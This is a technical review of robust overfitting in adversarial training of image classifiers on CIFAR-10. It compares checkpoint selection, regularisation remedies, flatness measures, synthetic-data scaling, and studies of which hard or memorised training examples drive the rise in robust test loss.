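| Checkpoints | PGD training | TRADES | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of both | 51.4% | 50.6% | TRADES, by 0.8 points |
| Last of PGD, best of TRADES | 51.4% | 45.0% | TRADES, by 6.4 points |
| Best of both | 43.2% | 45.0% | PGD, by 1.8 points |

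The second row shows the comparison to avoid, which is easy to make by accident when a new method's code stops training early and the baseline's does not.

The last row does not prove that plain training is better, because Rice and colleagues chose both checkpoints on the test set and do not report repeated runs. In the ResNet-18 experiments of Stutz and colleagues, early-stopped TRADES had an error 1.2 points lower than the early-stopped baseline. Together, the two studies suggest that the methods are about equally robust with early stopping.

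### Remedies for overfitting

Rice and colleagues then tested whether standard remedies for overfitting could replace early stopping. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each remedy at several strengths and reported the best strength for each. All values are test errors in per cent, and "clean, best" is the clean error at the checkpoint with the lowest robust error.

| Remedy | Robust, final | Robust, best | Difference | Clean, best |
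|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on a validation set | 46.9 | 46.7 | 0.2 | 18.2 |
| $\ell_1$ weight penalty | 53.0 | 48.6 | 4.4 | 15.4 |
| $\ell_2$ weight penalty | 55.2 | 46.4 | 8.8 | 14.9 |
| Cutout | 48.8 | 46.7 | 2.1 | 16.4 |
| Mixup | 49.1 | 46.3 | 2.8 | 19.0 |
| Unlabelled images added | 47.1 | 40.2 | 6.9 | 17.2 |

Cutout hides a square patch of each training image. The paper's main table misprints the $\ell_2$ difference as 55.2, which is the final error. An appendix gives the correct difference, 8.8, but lists the final error as 51.4%, which would make the difference 5.0. The paper's text also gives the final error as 55.2%, so 51.4% is probably another misprint.

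At the end of training, no remedy had a robust error as low as early stopping's. Cutout came closest among the remedies without extra data, with an error 1.9 points higher. The best checkpoints under $\ell_2$ regularization, cutout and mixup were at most 0.4 points better than the best one without a remedy, and only added data produced a clearly more robust checkpoint. The other three methods therefore mainly change how much robustness the model loses after its best checkpoint.

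Ranking the remedies by their difference would be misleading. The difference for the $\ell_1$ penalty is half that for $\ell_2$, but the best $\ell_1$ checkpoint is 2.2 points worse. Some of mixup's 2.8-point difference is fluctuation rather than overfitting, as in the run with unlabelled images. Rice and colleagues describe mixup's test curve as noisy but say it kept falling.

The best checkpoint with the $\ell_2$ penalty has about the same robust error as plain early stopping, but its clean error is 3.3 points lower. Rice and colleagues conclude that combining regularisation with early stopping brings no significant gain, which is true of robust error. The combination may still reduce clean error, but that result comes from one run and needs repeating.

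### What 1,344 models reveal about the gap

Kim and colleagues tested which properties of a model predict its gap. They varied eight settings: architecture, training method, attack steps, AWP, batch size, augmentation, extra data and early stopping. For each property they computed Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked in opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

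The correlation between robust loss on training images and the gap was −0.78. If we ignore ties, the model with the lower training loss had the larger gap in 89% of pairs.

Much of this correlation follows from the definition of the gap. If every model had the same test robustness, a better fit to the training set would always mean a larger gap. Kim and colleagues nevertheless suggest that lowering the training loss too far harms generalisation. The test robustness results are better evidence for this, because robustness was high among models with a robust training loss between 0.5 and 1.0, and not among those with the lowest losses. But these results don't establish that the training loss itself caused the difference, since early stopping and extra data can both raise the training loss and improve test robustness.

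The mixture of models also affects the correlation. The list of settings implies that 192 of the 1,344 models had only ordinary training. Such models usually have almost no robustness on either the training or the test set, so their robust training loss is very high and their gap is near zero. When Kim and colleagues computed the correlation separately for each training method, it averaged −0.58 across methods, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

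They warn about a more general form of this problem, Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two small networks have weight norms of 60 and 80 and gaps of 30 and 40 points, while two large networks have norms of 150 and 180 and gaps of 10 and 20 points. Among networks of the same size, the one with the larger norm has the larger gap, but the two large networks have larger norms and smaller gaps than the two small ones.

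In the same data, one measure based on weight norms had a correlation of 0.18 with the gap across all models but 0.37 among models with the same architecture. The overall correlation was lower because the measure's values differed by architecture, at roughly 50 to 100 for a ResNet-18 and 140 to 200 for a wide ResNet. Boundary thickness, a measure of the margin around the decision boundary, predicted the gap well for plain adversarial training but had a correlation of −0.02 overall. An earlier study had found it reliable after testing only plain adversarial training.

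A scatter plot of published models can suggest a trend that holds for none of the methods in it. Changing one setting at a time avoids this problem, but the result can depend on the other settings. When only AWP was switched on or off, the correlation between training loss and gap averaged −0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.69. Some of that spread is unavoidable, since a correlation computed from two models can only be +1 or −1 unless they tie.

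### Flatness

Some researchers compare methods by flatness, which measures how little the robust loss rises when the weights change. Stutz and colleagues define average-case flatness as

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[\hat L(\theta+\nu)\big] - \hat L(\theta)$$

where $\nu$ is a random change of up to half the norm of each layer's weights. They run the attack again after each change and average over ten changes. A lower value means a flatter loss.

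Across their models, this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with robust loss on test images, compared with 0.54 for a worst-case version, which searches for the most harmful change to the weights. Kim and colleagues, however, found that most flatness measures had little or no correlation with the gap. For the average-case measure, the correlation was −0.36, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps.

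Stutz and colleagues mainly predict test robust loss, whereas Kim and colleagues predict the gap, so both results can hold. For example, an ordinarily trained network has a high robust loss on test images and probably a sharp robust loss surface, but it has no gap because it also fails on attacked training images. Kim and colleagues also found that average-case flatness predicted robust accuracy better than it predicted the gap.

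This doesn't resolve the whole disagreement. Stutz and colleagues also plotted the gap and the best-to-last difference, and found that both were generally smaller for flatter models. They trained all of their own models adversarially, which may explain why they didn't see the opposite relationship. But Kim and colleagues, using a worst-case measure, found that flatter models had larger gaps even among models with a low robust training loss and no early stopping.

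Confidence may also account for some of the 0.85 correlation, because larger logits can raise both the robust loss and how much it changes. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, label smoothing cut the average-case value from 1.21 to 0.65 but lowered the final robust error by only 1.6 points. With MiSH, the value rose to 1.56 while the error fell by 3.0 points. Flatness may help explain why a method works, but it can't replace held-out robust error when comparing methods.

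Xu and Zhang combine flatness with the size of the weights. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, their bound on the gap contains the terms

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{2\lambda\sigma^2} + \sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where $\|W\|_F$ is the root of the sum of squared weights, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those weights, $\lambda$ is a constant, and $\sigma^2$ is a variance that they may choose freely. The best choice of $\sigma^2$ makes the sum proportional to $\sqrt{\|W\|_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)}$, and adding this up over layers gives their Weight-Curvature Index. If multiplying the weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged, the squared norm grows by $c^2$ and the curvature shrinks by the same factor, so the index stays the same.

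The index reportedly correlates strongly with robust generalisation during adversarial training. But a correlation during training is weak support for using the index to compare methods, because any quantity that grows steadily will correlate with a growing generalisation gap.

### How recent papers use the gap

Luo and colleagues (2026) treat a smaller gap under PGD-10 as a sign of milder robust overfitting. Their method, HICAT, extends DHAT and tries to stop a network from relying on misleading image backgrounds. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) also combines DHAT with AWP and with CFA, a method that adjusts training for each class.

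The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Adding the gap to the test accuracy recovers the training accuracy.

| Method | Test, PGD-10 | Gap, in points | Training, PGD-10 | Test, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 56.3 | 9.5 | 65.8 | 50.7 |
| AWP | 57.8 | 6.9 | 64.7 | 51.9 |
| DHAT | 60.5 | 3.5 | 64.0 | 53.1 |
| DHAT with AWP | 61.6 | 4.5 | 66.2 | 53.7 |
| DHAT with CFA | 62.7 | 6.3 | 69.0 | 54.1 |
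| HICAT | 61.9 | 2.9 | 64.7 | 54.6 |

HICAT and AWP have the same training accuracy, so HICAT's smaller gap comes entirely from better performance on test images. The test accuracy already shows this improvement.

Across the three versions of DHAT, test accuracy rises with the train-test gap, from plain DHAT, which has the lowest of both, to the version with CFA, which has the highest. The order is the same on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so choosing the version with the smallest gap would select the least robust one each time.

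The same conflict appears when Luo and colleagues add 50,000 generated images to CIFAR-10. For UIAT, an earlier method, accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 52.2% to 54.6%, but the gap grows from 7.9 to 9.4 points. If the gap measured robust overfitting, the extra images would have made overfitting worse while making the model more robust.

Both papers also stop training on CIFAR-10 only 20 epochs after the first drop in the learning rate, which may hide some robust overfitting.

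### Large synthetic datasets

Generated images have produced the largest improvements in robustness, and they also change how a training curve should be interpreted. Wang and colleagues generated up to 50 million CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. After ablation experiments that included early stopping, they concluded that the generated data eliminates robust overfitting. They also say that it reduces the "generalization gap between clean and robust accuracy", which is the difference between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on adversarial images, not the gap between training and test accuracy.

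Wang and colleagues define an epoch as 50,000 images, however large the generated set is, which keeps the computation per epoch constant. In their largest run, a fifth of the images in each batch are real, and over 2,000 epochs the network trains on each generated image 1.6 times on average and each real image 400 times. It could still memorise the real images, so robust loss should be measured separately on real training images, generated training images and real test images.

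Bartoldson and colleagues generated enough data to train most of their models on each image only once. For these models, the loss on a new batch, measured before the weight update, is a held-out loss for generated images, so memorisation can't lower it. Any remaining difference from the test loss must have other causes, such as differences between generated and real images or in how the two losses are measured.

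They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images and fitted the test loss with

$$\frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{M^\beta} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $M$ is the number of training images, and $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality. Every term falls or stays constant as $N$ and $M$ grow, so the formula can't describe a loss that rises through overfitting. It is suited to runs in which nearly every image is new.

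Better images also made extra data more useful. With the poorest generator, the best way to use ten times as much computation was to make the network 5.4 times larger and the dataset 1.9 times larger. With one of the best generators, it was to make the network 3.6 times larger and the dataset 2.7 times larger.

The largest diffusion-data model of Wang and colleagues reached 70.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record to 74%, using 300 million generated images. Their fitted curves level off near 90%, about the accuracy people reached on attacked images in a small study. The attack had changed roughly 10% of the images so much that their original labels no longer fitted. A robust error of zero is therefore not a realistic target. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance by scale alone would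 take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with just over $10^{21}$ for their best model.

Newer methods aren't necessarily closer to that limit, because many papers use much smaller training budgets. In their 2026 comparison with large-scale methods, Luo and colleagues report a highest CIFAR-10 accuracy of 62.2% for HICAT, using 200,000 generated images and 100 epochs. They present this as nearly equal to a 2021 method, which they list at 62.2% with 100 million generated images and 2,000 epochs. But Wang and colleagues list the 2021 method at 66.1% with the same network size, number of images and number of epochs. By that figure, HICAT is 3.9 points behind.

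### What a fair comparison reports

The most useful single number for choosing a method is robust test error at a checkpoint chosen on validation data. A fair comparison also needs enough detail to show where any improvement came from:

- **Training and test robust error at the selected and last checkpoints, for every method including the baseline.** Readers can then calculate the gap and the best-to-last difference themselves. Clean error at the same checkpoints shows whether robustness came at a cost.
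- **One attack and one loss for all methods.** The training budget should match too, since Wei and colleagues found that robust overfitting depends on it. If a method deliberately trains at a larger budget, the test budget must still be the same.
- **The same architecture, real data and augmentation.** If a method needs a different architecture or augmentation, a baseline with the same change shows how much the method itself adds.
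- **Total computation as well as epochs.** In the timings of Luo and colleagues, an epoch with AWP took 19% longer than one with TRADES on the same wide network. When Rice and colleagues added unlabelled images, each epoch took twice as much computation as a standard one.
- **How many settings the researchers tried for each method, and how they chose among them.** A new method with 20 trials has an advantage over a baseline with one.
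- **Results from several training runs.** Wang and colleagues trained one model five times and got an AutoAttack accuracy of 63.35 ± 0.12%. That spread applies to their setup, which includes weight averaging, and other methods may vary more.
- **The source and number of any added images, and how often the model saw them.** A baseline trained on the same images separates the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

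## Finding which examples drive the rise in test loss

A rise in average held-out robust loss shows that a model has become less robust, but not which images are responsible or why. The average could increase by 0.5 because the loss on every image rose by about 0.5, or because the loss on a tenth of them rose by 5 while the rest stayed the same. The losses and predictions saved for each image at each checkpoint can distinguish these cases. Finding the cause usually requires changing the training data and retraining.

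### Correctly and incorrectly classified images

A first step is to split the held-out images into those the model classifies correctly without an attack and those it gets wrong, then average robust loss over each group. Stutz and colleagues did this for the ResNet-18 whose test robust loss ended at 3.91. The loss exceeded that of uniform guessing mainly because it was extremely high on the images the model got wrong. On these images, PGD can only make the model more confident in an existing mistake. But robust loss also rose on the correctly classified images, so the overfitting was not limited to images the model got wrong.

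MART, which gives more weight to badly classified images, reduced the rise in loss in the same experiments. But its final robust error was only 1.8 points below the baseline's, so lowering the loss on misclassified images corrected few of them.

The groups of correctly classified and misclassified images should stay fixed, for example as they were at the best checkpoint. Otherwise both groups' average losses can rise without any change in the individual losses. Suppose three images that are correctly classified when clean each have a robust loss of 1, and two misclassified ones have losses of 3 and 7. The group averages are 1 and 5. If the model then learns to classify the clean version of the image with loss 3 correctly, but its robust loss stays the same, the averages become 1.5 and 7. Clean accuracy usually keeps rising during robust overfitting, so images do move between groups. Regrouping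 can't raise the overall average, but it can exaggerate the rise in each group's average.

Splitting images by whether the model classifies them correctly under attack causes a different problem. On CIFAR-10, an image whose loss rises above 2.3 is always misclassified, so it leaves the correct group. That group's average loss can therefore stay low even as the group shrinks.

### Comparing the best and last checkpoints

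The next step is to compare predictions on the same attacked test images at two checkpoints. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* does this for ResNet-18 models, using PGD-20 and averaging over ten seeds:

| Correct under attack at | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| both checkpoints | 34.4% | 40.2% |
| the best checkpoint only | 10.2% | 7.3% |
| the last checkpoint only | 3.3% | 3.7% |
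| neither checkpoint | 52.1% | 48.7% |

With plain adversarial training, the model lost robustness on about 1,020 of 10,000 test images and gained it on about 330, a net loss of 6.9 percentage points. Two equally good checkpoints would also differ on some images, with roughly as many gains as losses. If the 330 gains are this kind of turnover, about a third of the losses may be too.

The paper calls the images in the second row "forgotten". The last model still classifies more than 95% of them correctly when they are clean, but its accuracy on them drops sharply as the attack budget grows. Accuracy is near zero at 8/255 because the group contains only images that the last model gets wrong at that budget. The best model classified these images correctly even under attack, so they were probably easy to recognise from the start, but the high clean accuracy still shows that the last model can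 recognise them. Its decision boundary has moved closer to them, which is how robust error can rise while clean error stays flat or falls.

The forgotten images account for the rise in robust error, but probably for little of the rise in robust loss. In the run by Stutz and colleagues, average loss rose by 2.4 between the early-stopped and final checkpoints. If a tenth of the images had caused the entire increase, their loss would have had to rise by about 24 on average. Most of the extra loss must come from images that the best model already got wrong under attack. Explaining the rise in loss may therefore require examining different images from those that explain the rise in error.

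### Removing training examples by their current loss

Comparing checkpoints identifies the test images whose loss rose, but not the training images that caused the rise. To look for those, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, left out training examples according to their current loss under attack. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robust overfitting disappeared when they left out examples with a small loss, but remained when they left out examples with a large loss. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with $\ell_2$ attacks and with a wider network.

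Yu and colleagues removed small-loss examples from the beginning of training, but removed large-loss examples only from epoch 100, to keep the optimisation stable. In a follow-up, *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) removed small-loss examples only from epoch 100 and still greatly reduced the overfitting, so the difference in timing can't explain the contrast between the two experiments' results.

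The follow-up uses a threshold of 1.5 for "small" loss on CIFAR-10. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 22% for the correct class, so the model may still misclassify an image with "small" loss.

The group also changes throughout training, because an image drops out when its loss falls below the threshold and returns if its loss rises again. The procedure therefore stops the network from fitting any image much more closely than the threshold allows, but does not identify a fixed set of harmful images. The 2022 paper also separated images that already had a small loss before the learning rate dropped from those whose loss became small afterwards, and found that the latter caused most of the overfitting. I read this as evidence that fitting training images too closely after the drop does the harm, whichever images they are.

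Yu and colleagues also tried keeping the small-loss examples and making them harder to fit. One version shifts the weights to raise the loss on these examples. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.7% at the best checkpoint and 50.3% at the last, compared with 48.0% and 42.1% for plain adversarial training. The other version multiplies the loss on these examples by a factor greater than one. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was flat at 56.9%, but mostly because the attack was failing. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was only 28.1% at the best checkpoint and 26.9% at the last. Data-removal experiments also need to be checked with AutoAttack, because changing the training data can change how well PGD works.

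### Removing hard examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They rank the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often the model misclassified them during training, then remove the hardest or the easiest 10,000. They measure robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack, a strong attack similar in purpose to AutoAttack.

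| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.7% | 53.4% |

Removing a fifth of the training data made the model more robust, which is surprising given how much adversarial training usually benefits from more data.

Lee and colleagues define an image's difficulty by its training history, whereas Yu and colleagues define it by the image's current loss. Suppose the model misclassifies an image for 100 epochs, with a loss of about 3, then memorises it after the learning rate drops, and its loss falls to 0.3. The image is hard by the first definition but easy by the second, because its loss is now small. The training curves of Lee and colleagues suggest that this is common. When the learning rate dropped, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began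 to climb and test robust accuracy began to fall, while accuracy on the 10,000 easiest hardly changed. Both papers therefore point to the same period of training and, probably, to many of the same images.

The two results still seem to disagree, because removing large-loss examples from epoch 100 should have taken out many hard images just before the network memorised them, yet the overfitting persisted. Perhaps enough moderately hard images stayed below the threshold, or images returned to training when a different random crop lowered their loss. The overfitting may also have persisted because removing hard images is only a partial remedy. When Lee and colleagues removed the 5,000 hardest images, final robust accuracy rose from 46.1% to 48.8%, still well below the 51.8% in the table, which appears to come from a best checkpoint. Recording how many images meet both definitions at each epoch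 would show how far the two results conflict.

The hardest images come disproportionately from certain classes, so removing them also changes the class balance of the training data. With TRADES, removing the hardest 10% of all images raised robust accuracy from 54.1% to 54.6%, while removing the hardest 10% of each class raised it only to 54.2%. These differences are small, but they suggest that part of the benefit comes from the change in class balance.

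*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* uses a third definition and a different intervention. It trained 60 ResNet-18 models, using six methods with ten seeds each, and took each model at its best checkpoint. Under attack, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images, which the paper calls "unlearnable", and all 60 classified another 21,899 correctly. The paper then built training sets from the second group and replaced between 0% and 20% of the images with unlearnable ones. Robust test accuracy declined more during plain adversarial training as the share of unlearnable images increased. Because this design varies that share while keeping the training set the same size, it is better evidence of causation than a single removal. However, each replacement also removes an image that the network can learn from.

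The three definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | Set of images | Intervention | Effect on robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small current loss under attack | changes during training | removal | late decline disappears |
| Large current loss under attack | changes during training | removal | late decline remains |
| Often misclassified during training | fixed | removal | higher |
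| Misclassified under attack by 60 models | fixed | addition | steeper late decline |

### Memorisation and random labels

The most direct explanation of these results is memorisation. Once the network has learned what it can from the easier images, it lowers the training loss further by fitting details that identify individual images, and an attacker can exploit its reliance on those details. Lee and colleagues tested for this memorisation by training with and without the 5,000 hardest images. Robust accuracy on those images was up to 100% when the network had trained on them and about 0% when it had not. On the 5,000 easiest images, robust accuracy remained substantial even when the network had never seen them.

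Some of this contrast comes from how the images were selected. The hardest images are by definition the ones the model kept getting wrong, so a model that never trains on them will probably get them wrong too. The result shows that the network can fit these images without learning anything from the other images that transfers to them, but it doesn't show that fitting them harms other predictions.

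Random labels provide a stronger test. If the network learned something useful from the unlearnable images, giving them random labels should reduce robustness on test images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* shuffled their labels. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on these images, measured against the random labels, and the robust test curve looked the same as with the true labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images greatly reduced robust test accuracy.

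Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on their 5,000 hardest images and also tried removing them. The table gives accuracy at the end of plain adversarial training:

| The 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 86.8% | 46.1% |
| Random labels | 82.3% | 45.7% |
| Removed | 86.0% | 48.8% |

Training on the images with their true labels gave barely better robust accuracy than training on them with random labels, and leaving the images out gave better robust accuracy than either. The result of leaving them out is the most convincing evidence that memorising them does harm, because the random-label run alone could have followed the same curve for a different reason. The images are not pure noise, though, since clean accuracy was slightly higher with them and their true labels than without them.

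Networks can memorise far more than this, but their ability to do so depends on the training method. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier paper, *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), in which TRADES could fit attacked images whose labels were all random. Plain adversarial training failed to do this once the share of random labels passed a certain level, and the model then predicted no better than chance on both training and test images.

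*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* also proves a result about memorisation in a two-layer network. Each training example contains one of two robust features, plus random noise, and the network can represent only the first feature. If every training example contains the first feature, robust test error approaches zero. If a few contain the second instead, the network still learns the first feature, but it also memorises the noise in at least one of those few. An attacker can then use the memorised noise to raise robust test error to about one half. The proof assumes that the network can't represent the second feature, so it doesn't show that a ResNet-18 has a similar limitation.

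As evidence that the network's capacity is the limit, the paper reports that the number of unlearnable CIFAR-10 images falls from 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 to 1,559 for a wide ResNet. But these are training images, so a larger network may have memorised more of them by its best checkpoint, which would lower the count even if it had learned no better features. Counting the images that each network misclassifies when they are left out of training would distinguish memorisation from better features.

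### Softer labels on hard examples

If memorising hard images causes robust overfitting, training the network to be less confident on them should help. In adversarial distillation, a "student" network learns to match the predicted probabilities of a robust "teacher" model instead of the usual labels. The paper compared two teachers across five distillation methods. Robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.2 points with a teacher that was very confident on the unlearnable images, and by 0.5 points with one that was uncertain about them. Across a larger set of teachers, the teacher's uncertainty on these images correlated strongly with the student's final robustness.

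However, the teachers also differed in architecture and training, and a teacher that is uncertain on hard images may be less confident on all images. The correlation could therefore be due to softer labels overall rather than softer labels on hard images in particular.

Lee and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect. They compared uniform label smoothing with a version that smooths the labels of harder images more. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 51.8% without smoothing, 52.0% with uniform smoothing and 54.0% with smoothing in proportion to difficulty. The average amount of smoothing was nearly the same in both versions, so the extra gain must come from how the smoothing was distributed across images.

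### Label noise created by the attack

Dong and colleagues attribute the rise in test loss to the labels, which stay the same when the attack changes what an image shows. Suppose the labelled class has a true probability of 100% for every clean image and 90% after the attack. Keeping the original labels is then equivalent to mislabelling 10% of the attacked images.

Their theorem gives a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. The bound's main term is proportional to the attack budget and to how ambiguous the clean images are on average. The bound subtracts two corrections from this term, one that grows with the square of the budget and one that shrinks as the dataset grows. The theorem assumes that the attack targets an ideal classifier that outputs the true probability of every label. A further result extends the argument to trained classifiers, with extra error terms. If every clean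 image has only one plausible label, the bound is zero or negative, so it doesn't guarantee that any labels are wrong.

Dong and colleagues tested the idea without updating the attack during training. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained classifier, and then trained a new network on the fixed result in the ordinary way. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, test error fell and then rose markedly. It did not rise when they left the images unperturbed, or when they used random Gaussian noise instead, even at 80/255, a level they chose to make the task about as difficult as with the adversarial perturbations.

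These experiments show that overfitting can occur without an attack that adapts to the model, and that making images harder to classify is not enough to cause it. They don't show that wrong labels are the reason, because adversarial perturbations contain patterns that networks associate with other classes, whether or not a person would change the label. Training on such a pattern with the original label could have much the same effect as training on a wrong label. Human judgements of the perturbed training images would help to separate the two explanations. The experiments also used twice the usual perturbation budget and a tenth of the usual training data. In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people found that about 10% of attacked images no longer fitted their labels, so some real label noise is plausible at 8/255.

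Dong and colleagues also found that robust overfitting depends on data quality. They raised quality by selecting the training images on which an ensemble of models was most confident. But this method favours easy images as well as clearly labelled ones, so the result fits the memorisation explanation equally well.

A result from Lee and colleagues is evidence that ordinary labelling mistakes are not the main problem. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave a clean test accuracy of 77.6%, almost the same as the 78.5% from the 10,000 easiest. Mostly wrong labels could not have produced this. Adversarial training on the same hard images gave a robust accuracy of 8.7%, below chance, compared with 39.6% for the easy ones. The labels are therefore informative until the attack changes the images. This could be because the attack creates label noise, or because the hard images contain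 only features that an attack can overturn.

### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues study which features a network uses to classify images. Some features are shared by several classes, as wheels are by cars and trucks, while others are specific to one class. They argue that during adversarial training the network first learns shared features, which help robust classification, and later replaces many of them with class-specific features that lower the training loss further. Their measurements show that the network relies less on shared features after the best checkpoint, while robust test accuracy falls.

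The timing fits, but many other things change in those epochs, including the learning rate, the model's confidence and the number of memorised images. Losing shared features could cause the fall in robustness or be a side effect of memorisation. Soft labels don't separate these explanations, because they preserve more of the shared features and reduce overfitting but also reduce the pressure to memorise. A better test would penalise the model directly for losing shared features while keeping the labels and the fit to the training images the same.

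### Separating the image from the perturbation

In 2023, Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the image from that of the attack. From epoch 100, they either left examples with a loss below 1.5 unchanged, removed them, or kept the images without their perturbations. Removing the examples greatly reduced robust overfitting, but removing only the perturbations left it severe. They concluded that the clean images cause the overfitting.

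This counts against label noise on the small-loss examples as the main cause, because the original labels fit the unperturbed images. It is not evidence for or against label noise on the large-loss examples, which kept their perturbations. A more serious weakness of the comparison is that a network trained on many clean images trains on fewer adversarial ones, which could by itself reduce its robustness and produce the same curve. Measuring robust accuracy on the affected training images would help distinguish the two causes, because it should stay high if the network is overfitting and fall if the network is losing its ability to resist attacks.

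Yu and colleagues explain their result through "non-effective features", which are robust on the training images but not on test images. They argue that as the network fits the training set more closely, it learns more of these features until they dominate. This describes robust overfitting well, but a network that is robust on training images and not on test images must have such features almost by definition. The explanation would be more informative if researchers could identify the features before the test loss rises and show that suppressing them prevents the rise.
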